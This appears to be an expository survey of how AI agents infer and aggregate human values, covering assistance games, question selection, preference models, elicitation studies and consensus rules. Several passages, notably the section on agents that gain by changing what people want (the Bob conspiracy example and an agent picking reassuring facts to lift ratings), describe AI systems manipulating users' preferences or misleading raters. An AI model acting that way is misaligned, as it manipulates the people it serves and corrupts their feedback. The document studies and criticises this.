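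Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the robot would then infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Counting both, making one of each is worth 51 and making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same reasoning, one of each is better than two paperclips when θ is below about 0.554.

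The strategy depends on both players understanding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies as if the players could agree on them beforehand, and acknowledge that a real person and robot would have to coordinate in some other way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) adds that a person who teaches optimally has to think about both the task and how the robot learns, so an ordinary demonstration may be easier to give. An agent that assumes it is being taught can also read too much into what people do. If Maria turns the heating down because she has been gardening, the agent might conclude that she wants a colder house.

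### When a question is worth its cost

An agent whose reward depends on what the person really wants has a reason to ask when it is unsure. Suppose Maria's agent is setting up a new heat pump and has to decide whether to send the household's meter readings to the manufacturer, which could then diagnose faults remotely. The agent is 60% sure that Maria puts privacy before convenience. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth −1. If the agent keeps the readings private without asking, it can expect

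0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

If the agent asks first and Maria tells it her true priority, it will certainly act correctly. Asking is therefore worth 1 minus a penalty for her time and irritation, and the agent should ask whenever that penalty is less than 0.8.

If the agent were 95% sure, acting at once would be worth 0.9, and asking would be worthwhile only if the question itself subtracted less than 0.1 from the outcome's value. Higher stakes make asking more worthwhile. If the wrong action were worth −10 and the agent were 60% sure that Maria put privacy first, keeping the readings private would be worth −3.4, and the agent should ask even if the question subtracted 4.

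The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. Suppose Maria is in a hurry and has only a 90% chance of giving her true priority. Following her answer is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent should ask only if the burden of the question is less than 0.6. If her answers were right no more than 60% of the time, they would never be reliable enough to change the agent's decision, so it should not ask.

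Many language models learn from people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that training a model to produce highly rated single replies discourages it from asking for clarification. Raters can also approve of unhelpful actions by mistake, which rewards a model for misleading them.

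For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a player build a house, but only the player can see what the house should look like. Both gain a point for every correct block that either places or removes, and lose a point for every wrong one. With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its guesses lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the reward and the player's actions, and had the assistant use those predictions to plan.

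In tests with a simulated player, the new assistant reduced the blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with it and rated it almost as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. However, these players had a definite plan in front of them, which people seldom have for their values.

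### Choosing the most informative question

An agent that has decided to ask still has to choose a question. A common method is to choose the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

where *p* is the probability of each possibility and the sum covers all of them. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by how likely it is.

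Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four possible first priorities for Jonas's heating: the climate, his bills, safety, and independence from gas suppliers. The entropy is then 2 bits. The last column of the table uses the earlier rewards of 1 and −1, on the assumption that a gas boiler is right if bills come first and a heat pump is right otherwise. If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose the heat pump, which has an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

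| Question | Priorities that lead to "yes" | Expected information (bits) | Improvement in the heating decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want a reliable system? | All four | 0 | 0 |
| Does safety come first? | Safety | 0.81 | 0 |
| Would you keep a gas boiler if the gas were climate-neutral? | Climate, bills | 1 | 0 |
| Would you pay more to stop using gas? | Climate, safety, independence | 0.81 | 0.5 |
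| What matters most to you here? | (open answer) | 2 | 0.5 |

The question about climate-neutral gas gives the agent more information than the one about paying more, but it doesn't help with this decision. If Jonas says yes, the agent can't tell whether he cares most about the climate or his bills, and if he says no, the agent chooses the heat pump as it would have anyway. An agent with one decision to make should ask the question it expects to improve that decision most. Expected information is a better guide when the agent is building a profile for many later decisions it can't yet foresee.

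In practice, an agent can't list every possible set of priorities or every question it could ask. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, keep a sample of possible preferences and reweight it after every answer. Their program searches for the next question by combining the best candidate so far with some random exploration, which they prove is more efficient than a purely random search. *Preference Construction* (2025) chooses comparisons based on how much information a whole series of answers should provide, since a first question that reveals little by itself can make a second one more useful.

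Language models let researchers apply the same idea to questions in ordinary language. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks the question it predicts will be most informative. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis about the customer. Its questions were more informative than the alternatives' and made it more likely to find the product the customer wanted.

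### From comparisons to a reward function

Many preference-learning systems ask only one kind of question: which of two options do you prefer? The usual way to turn the answers into a reward function is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s. It gives each option a score R and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β included in the scores. The program looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

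Suppose Jonas compares various offers and prefers a heat pump to a gas boiler three times out of four, and a gas boiler to electric heaters two times out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the heat pump scores ln 3, or 1.10, above the boiler, and the boiler scores ln 2, or 0.69, above the heaters. If we set the heaters at 0, the boiler scores 0.69 and the heat pump 1.79. The model can now predict a comparison that Jonas never made, with odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86, that he would prefer the heat pump to the heaters.

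Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. To predict Jonas's opinion of a new option, the agent needs a rule for scoring options by their features. If the rule is a weighted sum of how well the option serves each value, the weights are his value priorities, provided he chose for the sake of those values. But the PRISM analysis showed that people who compare chatbot replies seldom mention values among their reasons.

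*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes an influential 2017 system that trained a machine using human comparisons. A program selected pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour, and people said which clip they preferred. A neural network learned a reward function from their answers, the machine practised to increase that reward, and the cycle repeated. RLHF applies a similar method to language models' replies.

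Bradley-Terry scores can't represent circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) says that such preferences are common and gives the example of a person who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. This example isn't circular. A model could handle it by scoring each combination of speed and sound, but not by adding separate scores for speed and sound. An agent that added them would choose the fast, silent robot, which this person likes least.

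### Questions written by language models

An agent can learn from a comparison which option someone prefers, while an open question can also bring out a consideration the developers never thought of. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write questions for people and then predict their judgements. They recruited 388 participants for three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding whether email addresses are valid. Each participant gave information for up to five minutes. Some answered GPT-4's open questions, some answered its yes-or-no questions, and others judged examples it had invented. For comparison, another group wrote a paragraph about what they wanted, and in the article task two more groups rated existing articles.

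Participants then judged a set of test cases, such as 16 articles or 28 situations involving stolen bread. GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would say yes, and the researchers scored it by the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. The scoring also rewarded methods that learned quickly within the five minutes. For recommendations, open questions did better than both the paragraph and the rated articles. They also did better than the paragraph for email addresses, and about as well as it in the moral task. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and yes-or-no questions were among the easiest.

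The moral task is the closest of the three to value inference, since the other two concern preferences for articles and beliefs about valid email addresses. So the study gives little reason to think that asking people questions reveals their values better than letting them write freely for five minutes. The study is also small, with 20 to 30 people for each method in each task, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Li and colleagues call the bread scenarios very simplistic.

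Researchers have since trained models to ask better questions, but mostly with simulated users. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on questions that led to better answers for people with invented personas, and its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. *BED-LLM* (2025) chose questions by expected information to learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users, and recommended films that those users rated more highly. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) let a model ask up to ten questions. If the simulated user's profile didn't contain the answer, the program recorded "no preference".

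Simulated users tend to answer more helpfully than real people do. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of robots that ask which object a person means, simulated users gave long answers to open questions, while 89% of Korean participants' answers were three words or fewer. A question that would yield 2 bits if Jonas explained himself may yield much less if he types "the cost". Real people can also have preferences that no profile lists, and a simulation that records "no preference" in those cases teaches the model to move on when it should ask again.

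Shankar and colleagues tested three ways of asking with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, for whom effort matters a great deal. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. Each of them completed a questionnaire about the robot's speed, distance and notifications, compared pairs of settings, and commented freely on what they had seen. The order of these tasks varied between participants.

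| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Pairwise comparison | 30 min (limit) | About 41 of 153 pairs |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours. A program that chose only the most informative pairs would need fewer comparisons, but Shankar and colleagues think it would still be too demanding for these users. Participants rated giving free comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took longer.

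A language model then turned each person's comments into rules for the robot and gave a reason for each rule. The reasons matter because someone who wants a slower robot may have trouble moving out of its way or may just want to feel safe, and the two call for different behaviour when the robot is across the room. Occupational therapists judged that the rules were safe and reflected what people had said. The participants did not then live with a robot that followed the rules.

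### Burden, wording and correction

HCI researchers can measure how much a question burdens the user, which the ask-or-act calculation takes as given. In *ProCompNav*, the typical participant answered a yes-or-no question in 2.7 seconds and an open one in 9.3 seconds, and all 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions. Fourteen also preferred to get their questions together rather than be interrupted several times. An agent could therefore ask Maria two or three yes-or-no questions together and save an open one for when none of its explanations fits her answers.

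The burden of being asked questions also varies with the person and the occasion. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports that users often prefer a direct answer to being asked a question, but are more receptive to questions when they want advice about a dilemma or help with creative work. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) followed three people over six or seven sessions each. Some of their preferences about how a system should ask them questions settled quickly, while others kept changing with the task. Liscio and colleagues (2023) suggest that an agent should decide when to stop asking based partly on how much time and effort people have spent and whether its estimates are still changing.

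The wording of a question can affect how well the answer fits the agent's model of how people choose. Suppose one driver sets out in heavy traffic, takes every turn correctly and arrives late, while another has clear roads, takes a wrong turn and still arrives early. Someone asked which drive was better might compare the results or the decisions. In one common model, people compare the reward each drive collected. In another, they compare how far each driver's decisions fell short of the best possible. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that when a question was worded to suit one of these models, a program more often learned near-optimal behaviour from the answers. Rewording a question takes much less work than building a better model of human judgement, but it also means that the developer influences what people report.

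People also need to be able to correct the agent, and asking them questions can make them less likely to do so. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant recommended plans to 180 participants for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. It first asked half of them two questions about their preferences and followed their answers. Everyone saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, if someone needed a smart lock within a week and said they wanted to install it themselves, the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

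| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Plans where people asked for a change to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |

The last row shows a benefit, since the assistant had already dealt with preferences that people would otherwise have had to explain later. Participants who answered questions were also more satisfied, and only 17% of them agreed that answering took extra effort. But they accepted more faulty plans, especially when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other faults). The plans that followed questions were also more personal, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a plan that suited them.

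This is a problem for an agent that treats acceptance as evidence. If Maria answers two questions and then approves a heating plan without reading it closely, her approval is weak evidence that the agent has understood her priorities. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it asked about, show which requirements it has checked, and sometimes prompt people to compare the plan with what they need.

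### What the agent and the person have to know

All of these methods assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Suppose the agent considers only two pairs of weights that Jonas might give to sustainability and savings, (2, 1) and (1, 2). It asks him five questions, each offering a choice between a sustainable electric appliance and a cheap gas one. Jonas always chooses the electric one because he is afraid of gas. With β at 1, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of sustainability by about 2.7, so after five answers the agent is more than 99% sure that Jonas puts sustainability first. By the earlier calculation, another question would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about 0.013, so the agent stops asking even though its explanation of his choices is wrong.

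To reduce this risk, developers can reserve some probability for "none of these" and have the agent ask an open question before it stops. *BED-LLM* avoids a fixed list by describing each user's tastes in a paragraph of text. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues reported that the model's questions raised considerations they had not thought of, so a good open question can help the person as well as the agent find new considerations.

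The person also has to answer truthfully. In an assistance game they have no reason to lie, because the robot is trying to get them what they want. Outside the game, the wish to look good can distort what people tell an agent, as it distorts their answers to questionnaires. Jonas might hide a health problem because he doesn't know who will see his answers. Liscio and colleagues warn that people may also mislead their agents deliberately, which becomes more tempting when one decision depends on many people's answers.

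The assumption that people know their own values is the hardest to defend. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows θ completely and that θ stays fixed during the game. Liscio and colleagues object that people's value priorities are often implicit and change over time. They recommend asking people what motivated a particular action rather than how they rank their values in general. Jonas can probably explain why he rejected a quotation last week more reliably than he can say whether he values security over universalism.

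It is also hard to tell who is right when an agent and a person disagree. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people exchanged an average of 159 messages with a chatbot over a month, and a language model used the conversations to predict their answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. The predictions matched their answers moderately well but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Participants complained that the model read too much into what they happened to mention, but some valued the connections it found between different parts of their lives. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence of accuracy, given how readily people accepted faulty plans after being asked two questions.

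A model could misjudge how much a person values tradition because the subject seldom comes up in conversation with a chatbot, or the questionnaire could be wrong because people overstate how much they value it. More questions could help to decide between these explanations if the person already had a settled view. But if Jonas has never had to choose between safety and the climate, he may rank them for the first time when the agent asks, in which case his answer would not describe an existing ranking.

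## How questions and dialogue change people's values

Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while answering a question instead of recalling one they already had. Jonas might form his ranking of safety and the climate this way. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who did much of the early research, argued that people construct many of their preferences. When they do, an agent's question helps to produce the ranking it was meant to discover.

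### Answers that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people can reverse a preference when researchers change only how they ask about it. In an invented example similar to their bets, one bet gives a 90% chance of winning €10 and another gives a 20% chance of winning €45, so both are worth €9 on average. People often choose the safer bet from such a pair but name a higher price for the long shot, perhaps €12 compared with €8. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the amount of money.

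An agent that saw only this person's choice would infer that they value security over gain, while one that saw only the prices would infer the opposite. Lowering β in the noisy-choice model doesn't solve the problem, because random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, and the observed reversals mostly go one way.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews many similar findings. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. The order of survey questions affects the answers. Hunger changes how patient people are. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. An agent that asks Jonas to pick between two heating systems may therefore strengthen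 whichever preference he expresses.

The agent still has something to infer. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, which last longest. Jonas may invent his opinion of a particular quotation on the spot, but he has worried about his children's safety for years. It is harder to infer how he ranks two lasting values that he has never had to trade against each other, because he can sincerely hold both without having a settled ranking.

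The agent can check for this by asking in more than one way. It could have Jonas choose between a heat pump and a gas boiler, and a week later ask how much extra he would pay for the heat pump. If both answers favour the heat pump, the agent has better evidence than either answer gives alone. If they conflict, it should record that his ranking is unsettled, because averaging them would produce a precise-looking weight that doesn't describe any preference he holds.

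### Does reflection improve the answer?

Some researchers accept that people construct their preferences and conclude that an agent should help them do it well. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a program to do this. The user starts with a value, such as respect, and watches a few short episodes of a software agent's behaviour, chosen by the program to differ from one another. The user says whether each episode is respectful and why. A language model then lists features the user may be relying on and suggests others to consider. If the discussion changes the user's mind, they judge the episodes again. Once the user says their view is stable, the program presents the episode whose classification is most uncertain for them to judge. A language model then uses the whole conversation to classify new episodes on the user's behalf.

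In one study, 21 people judged whether a character gathering apples and rubbish in four neighbouring orchards behaved respectfully towards the other owners. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when it might harm somebody whichever way it went. Each person talked to the program for just over 15 minutes on average, then labelled 50 scenarios. Blair and colleagues compared the program with small neural networks and with a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue.

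| Method | Agreement with people's labels: respect | Agreement with people's labels: car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |

Pooling everybody's labels predicted judgments of respect no better than guessing, which would score 50%. Blair and colleagues identified 12 features that participants used to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set. People agreed more about the car, and with 30 labels each the networks beat the dialogue, which needed only six examples. The program ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

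The comparison with the version without dialogue is weakened because participants gave their labels after the dialogue. In interviews, five people in the respect study described revising their ideas after reading the program's suggestions. Dialogue could therefore raise the score because it gave the model better information about what people already thought, or because it moved people towards features the model had named, which would make their labels easier to predict.

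The car study gives some support to the first explanation. Only one of the nine participants revised their earlier judgements, yet the dialogue improved accuracy by 12 percentage points. But with so few people, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. A better experiment would have people label scenarios before the dialogue, straight after it and again a month later. If the program predicted only the second set well, it would have learned a short-lived view that it had helped to create.

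### Amber and the three possible faults

Liscio and colleagues want agents to help people reflect on public decisions too. They would combine this reflection with deliberation, in which people discuss a question with others who rank values differently. They call the approach hybrid because it needs both human and artificial intelligence. Online debates without a moderator often become polarized and leave people out, and there are too few human moderators for large debates. Liscio and colleagues therefore suggest software that adds targeted comments to draw participants into a real exchange.

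In their example, an agent has estimated the priorities of Amber, the citizen debating pandemic rules, and they differ noticeably from the group's. The difference could be real or come from a fault in any of the three steps of value inference. Suppose the group puts safety first, but the agent has inferred from Amber's vote to let visitors back into nursing homes that she puts freedom first. The agent can ask her why she voted that way.

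| Amber's answer | Likely fault | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Her father is lonely, and nothing on the list describes that | The list lacks a relevant value | Value identification |
| She supported the proposal because it required visitors to take a test | The agent misread a vote for safety | Value estimation |
| Her ranking is right, but she doubts that the group's is so different | The group ranking may misrepresent its members | Value aggregation |

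A second vote of the same kind would not have distinguished these explanations. Amber may also answer that she does put freedom first and knows that most people don't. Liscio and colleagues accept this outcome because her agent has still helped her think about her priorities. If she and others find a fault, they can ask for a remedy, such as a language model that works better in a minority language. Liscio and colleagues insist that software should not make such changes by itself.

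They do not discuss a drawback of this example. Amber's agent questions her because she differs from the group. If every agent used this trigger, people with unusual priorities would have to explain themselves repeatedly, and some would probably move towards the majority to end the questions. Nobody would check the people whom the program had wrongly placed in the majority. Suppose it estimates that 80 out of 100 participants put safety first and is wrong about ten of them. Their agents would not question those ten, and the group would look more united than it is. Agents should also question a random sample of the people who seem to agree.

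### Checking the result and knowing when to stop

Liscio and colleagues distinguish two checks on value inference. Verification tests whether each step works as its designers intended, for example whether the program finds the same values in Amber's comments as trained annotators do. Validation tests whether the system satisfies its users. Tzeng and Dignum set a stricter standard for validation by requiring the system's decisions to align with human values or the principles of a society. The two standards give different results when a user is satisfied with a mistaken profile, as Amber might be with a flattering description of herself that predicts none of her votes.

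To find a mistake, Amber needs what Liscio and colleagues call an actionable explanation, one that a person or an agent can use to change something. If her agent says only "You value freedom", she has nothing to correct. It could tell her that it put freedom above safety because of her vote on nursing homes, that she gave no reason for the vote, and that it would reverse the order if she had been relying on the tests. She could then correct its interpretation of one vote without arguing about her whole character.

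No one has a satisfactory rule for when this process should stop. Liscio and colleagues compare the problem to saturation in interview studies, where researchers stop once further interviews add nothing new. But Amber's answers could stop changing because the agent has understood her, because she is tired, or because the agent has talked her into its own interpretation.

The program of Blair and colleagues has an explicit rule. It leaves the first stage when the user confirms that their view is stable, and the second when its uncertainty about every remaining episode is low enough. It calculates uncertainty as

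U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|,

where p₁ is the probability it gives to "respectful" and p₀ the probability it gives to "disrespectful". With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, U is 0.1. This measures how confident the model is, and a model that has misunderstood the user can be very confident. The studies didn't test the rule either, because the researchers limited everyone to one extra round of each stage to save time.

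An agent could add a delay to such a rule. It would stop asking for the day once Amber's answers stopped changing, then ask the same question in different words some weeks later. It would treat her ranking as settled only if the second answer matched the first, and would still reopen the question if she objected to a decision.

### Being convinced and being correct

A person's agreement is weaker evidence when an agent has just explained its reasoning to them. In *AI and My Values*, 13 of 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values after spending up to two hours examining what a language model had inferred from their chats. The study separates this perceived agreement from actual agreement and also reports in detail how well the model predicted participants' questionnaire answers.

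Across the nineteen values, the correlation between predictions and answers was about 0.58. On the six-point scale, 30.1% of predictions matched exactly and 63.6% came within one point. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered 4 would come within one point of anyone who answered 3, 4 or 5. Weighted kappa is stricter because it corrects for chance agreement and penalises large misses more than small ones.

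| Value | Predictions within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Control over resources | 49% | 0.11 |
| Freedom of thought | 75% | 0.01 |

The model's predictions about freedom of thought were usually close, but they did not show which participants valued it more than others. Most people probably gave similar answers, so the same prediction could be close for most of them. Such predictions would not help an agent that has to distinguish one person's values from another's.

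Participants also compared a chart of their questionnaire answers with a chart of the model's predictions, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, even though most participants were convinced that AI can understand human values.

The interviews show how an explanation can change the standard people judge it by. One participant had given a 5 to living in a secure and stable country. The model predicted a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading this, he said the model was right and that he just didn't think about it. However, people don't often tell a chatbot about the stability of their country, so his silence was very weak evidence that he didn't value it. If the researchers had then asked him to retake the questionnaire, the model's accuracy might have risen because he had accepted its mistake.

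Other participants changed their minds for better reasons. Two realized from the model's explanations that they had misread some of the questions. Another rejected the inference that wealth mattered little to him, which the model had based partly on his eating a cheap kebab for lunch. The study recommends that systems show the evidence behind each inference, give reasons for and against it, and state their uncertainty. An agent could have told the man who valued security that it had no evidence either way.

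### When an agent gains by changing what people want

Unlike the model in that study, which had no incentive to persuade anybody, agents that learn to maximize people's satisfaction can do well either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by letting the reward function change over time. In its model, θ stands for the state of mind that shapes how a person evaluates things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action affects both the next situation and the next θ.

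In one example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the idea, so he rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure +100. If leaving the original Bob alone scores 0, showing him the theories breaks even after two rounds and is 800 points ahead after ten. Exposure comes out ahead because the agent adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and the changed Bob gives higher ones, though the agent has no goal concerning conspiracy theories.

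Carroll and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't depend on Bob's numbers. They consider cases where a person can have either of two reward functions and the agent can irreversibly switch the person from the first to the second. If the person's average reward after the switch can exceed the best average available without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. Planning less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. An agent that considers only the next click will offer clickbait, even if users later lose trust in everything it recommends.

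Developers could try to solve the problem by deciding which version of a person should judge the agent. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find a serious flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the agent for changing Bob |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| The person at the start | Can lock in preferences the person would have outgrown |
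| The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often leaves the agent with nothing it may do |
| The person now, ignoring later effects | Allows clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
| One version that the developers consider correct | The developers have to choose that version |
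| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the agent at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The third row can go wrong in a less obvious way. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. An agent that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

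An agent that infers values can have the same incentive even if it isn't rewarded for user satisfaction. If developers score it on how well it predicts Jonas's answers, it could raise its score by understanding him better or by making his answers more predictable, for instance by repeating that he is "a safety-first person" until he describes himself that way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning individuals' preferences but acknowledges that such a system would know which arguments and emotional appeals work best on each user. It warns that the system could gradually shift users towards what is commercially or politically valuable while appearing to serve their wishes.

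### Change that no agent caused

Agents can't avoid this danger by holding people to their first answers, because values also change without AI's influence. Kanwal and Tran cite large surveys in which values differ between generations, partly depending on how secure people were when young. Individuals also tend to care more about close relationships and emotional stability as they age. Tzeng and Dignum add that behaviour and values shape each other, and that people often compromise temporarily, then return to their earlier values. So if Jonas puts money first during a month of unemployment, his agent should not immediately rewrite his profile.

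McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is an ongoing process between people and agents. On this view, an agent has to keep checking its estimates of a person's values, and each check gives it another opportunity to influence that person.

Carroll and colleagues say that an agent influences a person's reward function if that function develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. Nobody can observe what Jonas would have thought without his agent. But a company could let the agent discuss priorities with a randomly chosen half of its customers and survey both halves a year later. If the customers who had these discussions cared much less about safety than the others, the discussions would be the likely cause. The company would still have to decide whether the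 change was good.

### Telling reflection from manipulation

Kanwal and Tran argue that an agent should keep changes in people's values coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and empowering. These are sensible aims, but a developer needs something to check. Four tests would make them more concrete:

- **Gain:** does the agent, or the company behind it, do better if the person changes in this direction?
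- **Opposing case:** does the new ranking survive the best argument for the old one?
- **Disclosure:** does the person still endorse the change after learning how the agent chose what to tell them?
- **Consent of the earlier self:** would the person have agreed beforehand to a conversation of this kind, without knowing how it would end?

In one version of Jonas's story, his agent learns from customers' satisfaction ratings. In October he is afraid of gas and wants a heat pump. Over several weeks the agent tells him how rarely modern boilers leak and asks what else his family could do with the money. Everything it says is true. By December, Jonas puts savings first, wants a gas boiler and says he is relieved to have stopped worrying. The agent chose the reassuring facts because customers who feel relieved give higher ratings.

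This is hard to call plain manipulation, because Jonas's fear may have been exaggerated, and reflection should involve learning the real risk. If the October Jonas rated the conversation's result below the result of saying nothing, the strictest rule in the table of eight would still forbid the conversation, protecting him from influence but leaving him misinformed.

The four tests give a more useful answer. The agent fails the first because it had something to gain from Jonas's relief. His satisfaction therefore can't count as evidence for the December ranking, though the ranking could still be right. The agent probably passes the fourth. The October Jonas would have hated the boiler, but he might well have agreed to hear the facts about gas leaks. He would have been less likely to agree to weeks of facts selected to calm him.

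For the other two tests, the agent should show Jonas the facts it left out, including any remaining danger from gas and the heat pump's advantages, and tell him why it stressed the reassuring ones. If he still wants the boiler, the conversation has probably corrected a mistaken belief, and his concern for safety may not have changed. If his fear returns, the agent had only calmed him temporarily.

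Passing all four tests would not prove that Jonas had reached his true priorities. He might accept the disclosure because he had come to trust the agent too much, just as the man who had valued security accepted a poor explanation. A friend or an independent adviser should argue the opposing case to him, and the agent should wait a few weeks before asking again. Until then, the agent should keep both the October and December rankings, with a note of what it told him in between, and should not order the boiler.

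## Combining the values of many people

Even if Jonas settles on a ranking, his agent can't simply act on it, because Maria and the children have to live with the same boiler. Even with perfect information about every member's priorities, an agent that serves a group needs a rule for combining them when they conflict.

Suppose five flats share one heat pump, which an agent runs for all the residents. The manufacturer could find faults sooner if it received readings from every flat, but the readings would also show when people are at home. The pump can send all the readings or none. Each resident divides a total weight of 1 between privacy and convenience, and their weights on privacy are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The agent will withhold the readings if the group's weight on privacy is above 0.5.

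Whoever chooses the rule for combining these weights decides whether to follow the four residents who care little about privacy or make a concession to the fifth. This is an ethical choice, even though it looks like arithmetic in the software.

### The consensus that minimises disagreement

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a method that covers a whole range of such rules. If x_i is the weight that person *i* gives to a value, the consensus is the number *s* that minimises

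Σ |x_i − s|^p.

The developer chooses *p*, a number no smaller than 1 that controls how much large disagreements count compared with small ones. When *p* is 1, a gap of 0.6 between a person and the consensus counts six times as much as a gap of 0.1, and when *p* is 2, it counts 36 times as much. As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest gap matters.

| p | Consensus | How to find it | Sum of the five gaps | Largest gap |
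|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Middle weight (median) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.34 | Average (mean) | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Towards infinity | 0.50 | Halfway between the lowest and highest | 1.60 | 0.40 |

When *p* is 1, the consensus is the median because moving away from it in either direction increases the total gap. Raising the consensus slightly from 0.2 brings it closer to two residents but further from three, and lowering it slightly brings it closer to one but further from four.

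Lera-Leri and colleagues call the rule utilitarian when *p* is 1, because it minimises the group's total disagreement. They call it egalitarian when *p* is infinity, because it does as much as possible for the person furthest from the consensus, and they connect it with John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The agent in the flats shares the readings when *p* is 1, but is undecided when *p* is infinity, because the consensus is then exactly 0.5.

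These labels assume that a person's distance from the consensus measures how badly the consensus serves them. If the residents' dissatisfaction grew with the square of the distance, a utilitarian would choose the mean instead of the median. The egalitarian label is more misleading, because the method protects whoever has the most unusual weight, who is not always the person with the most to lose. The resident at 0.9 may be hiding from a violent former partner or may just dislike large companies, and the method would treat both cases alike.

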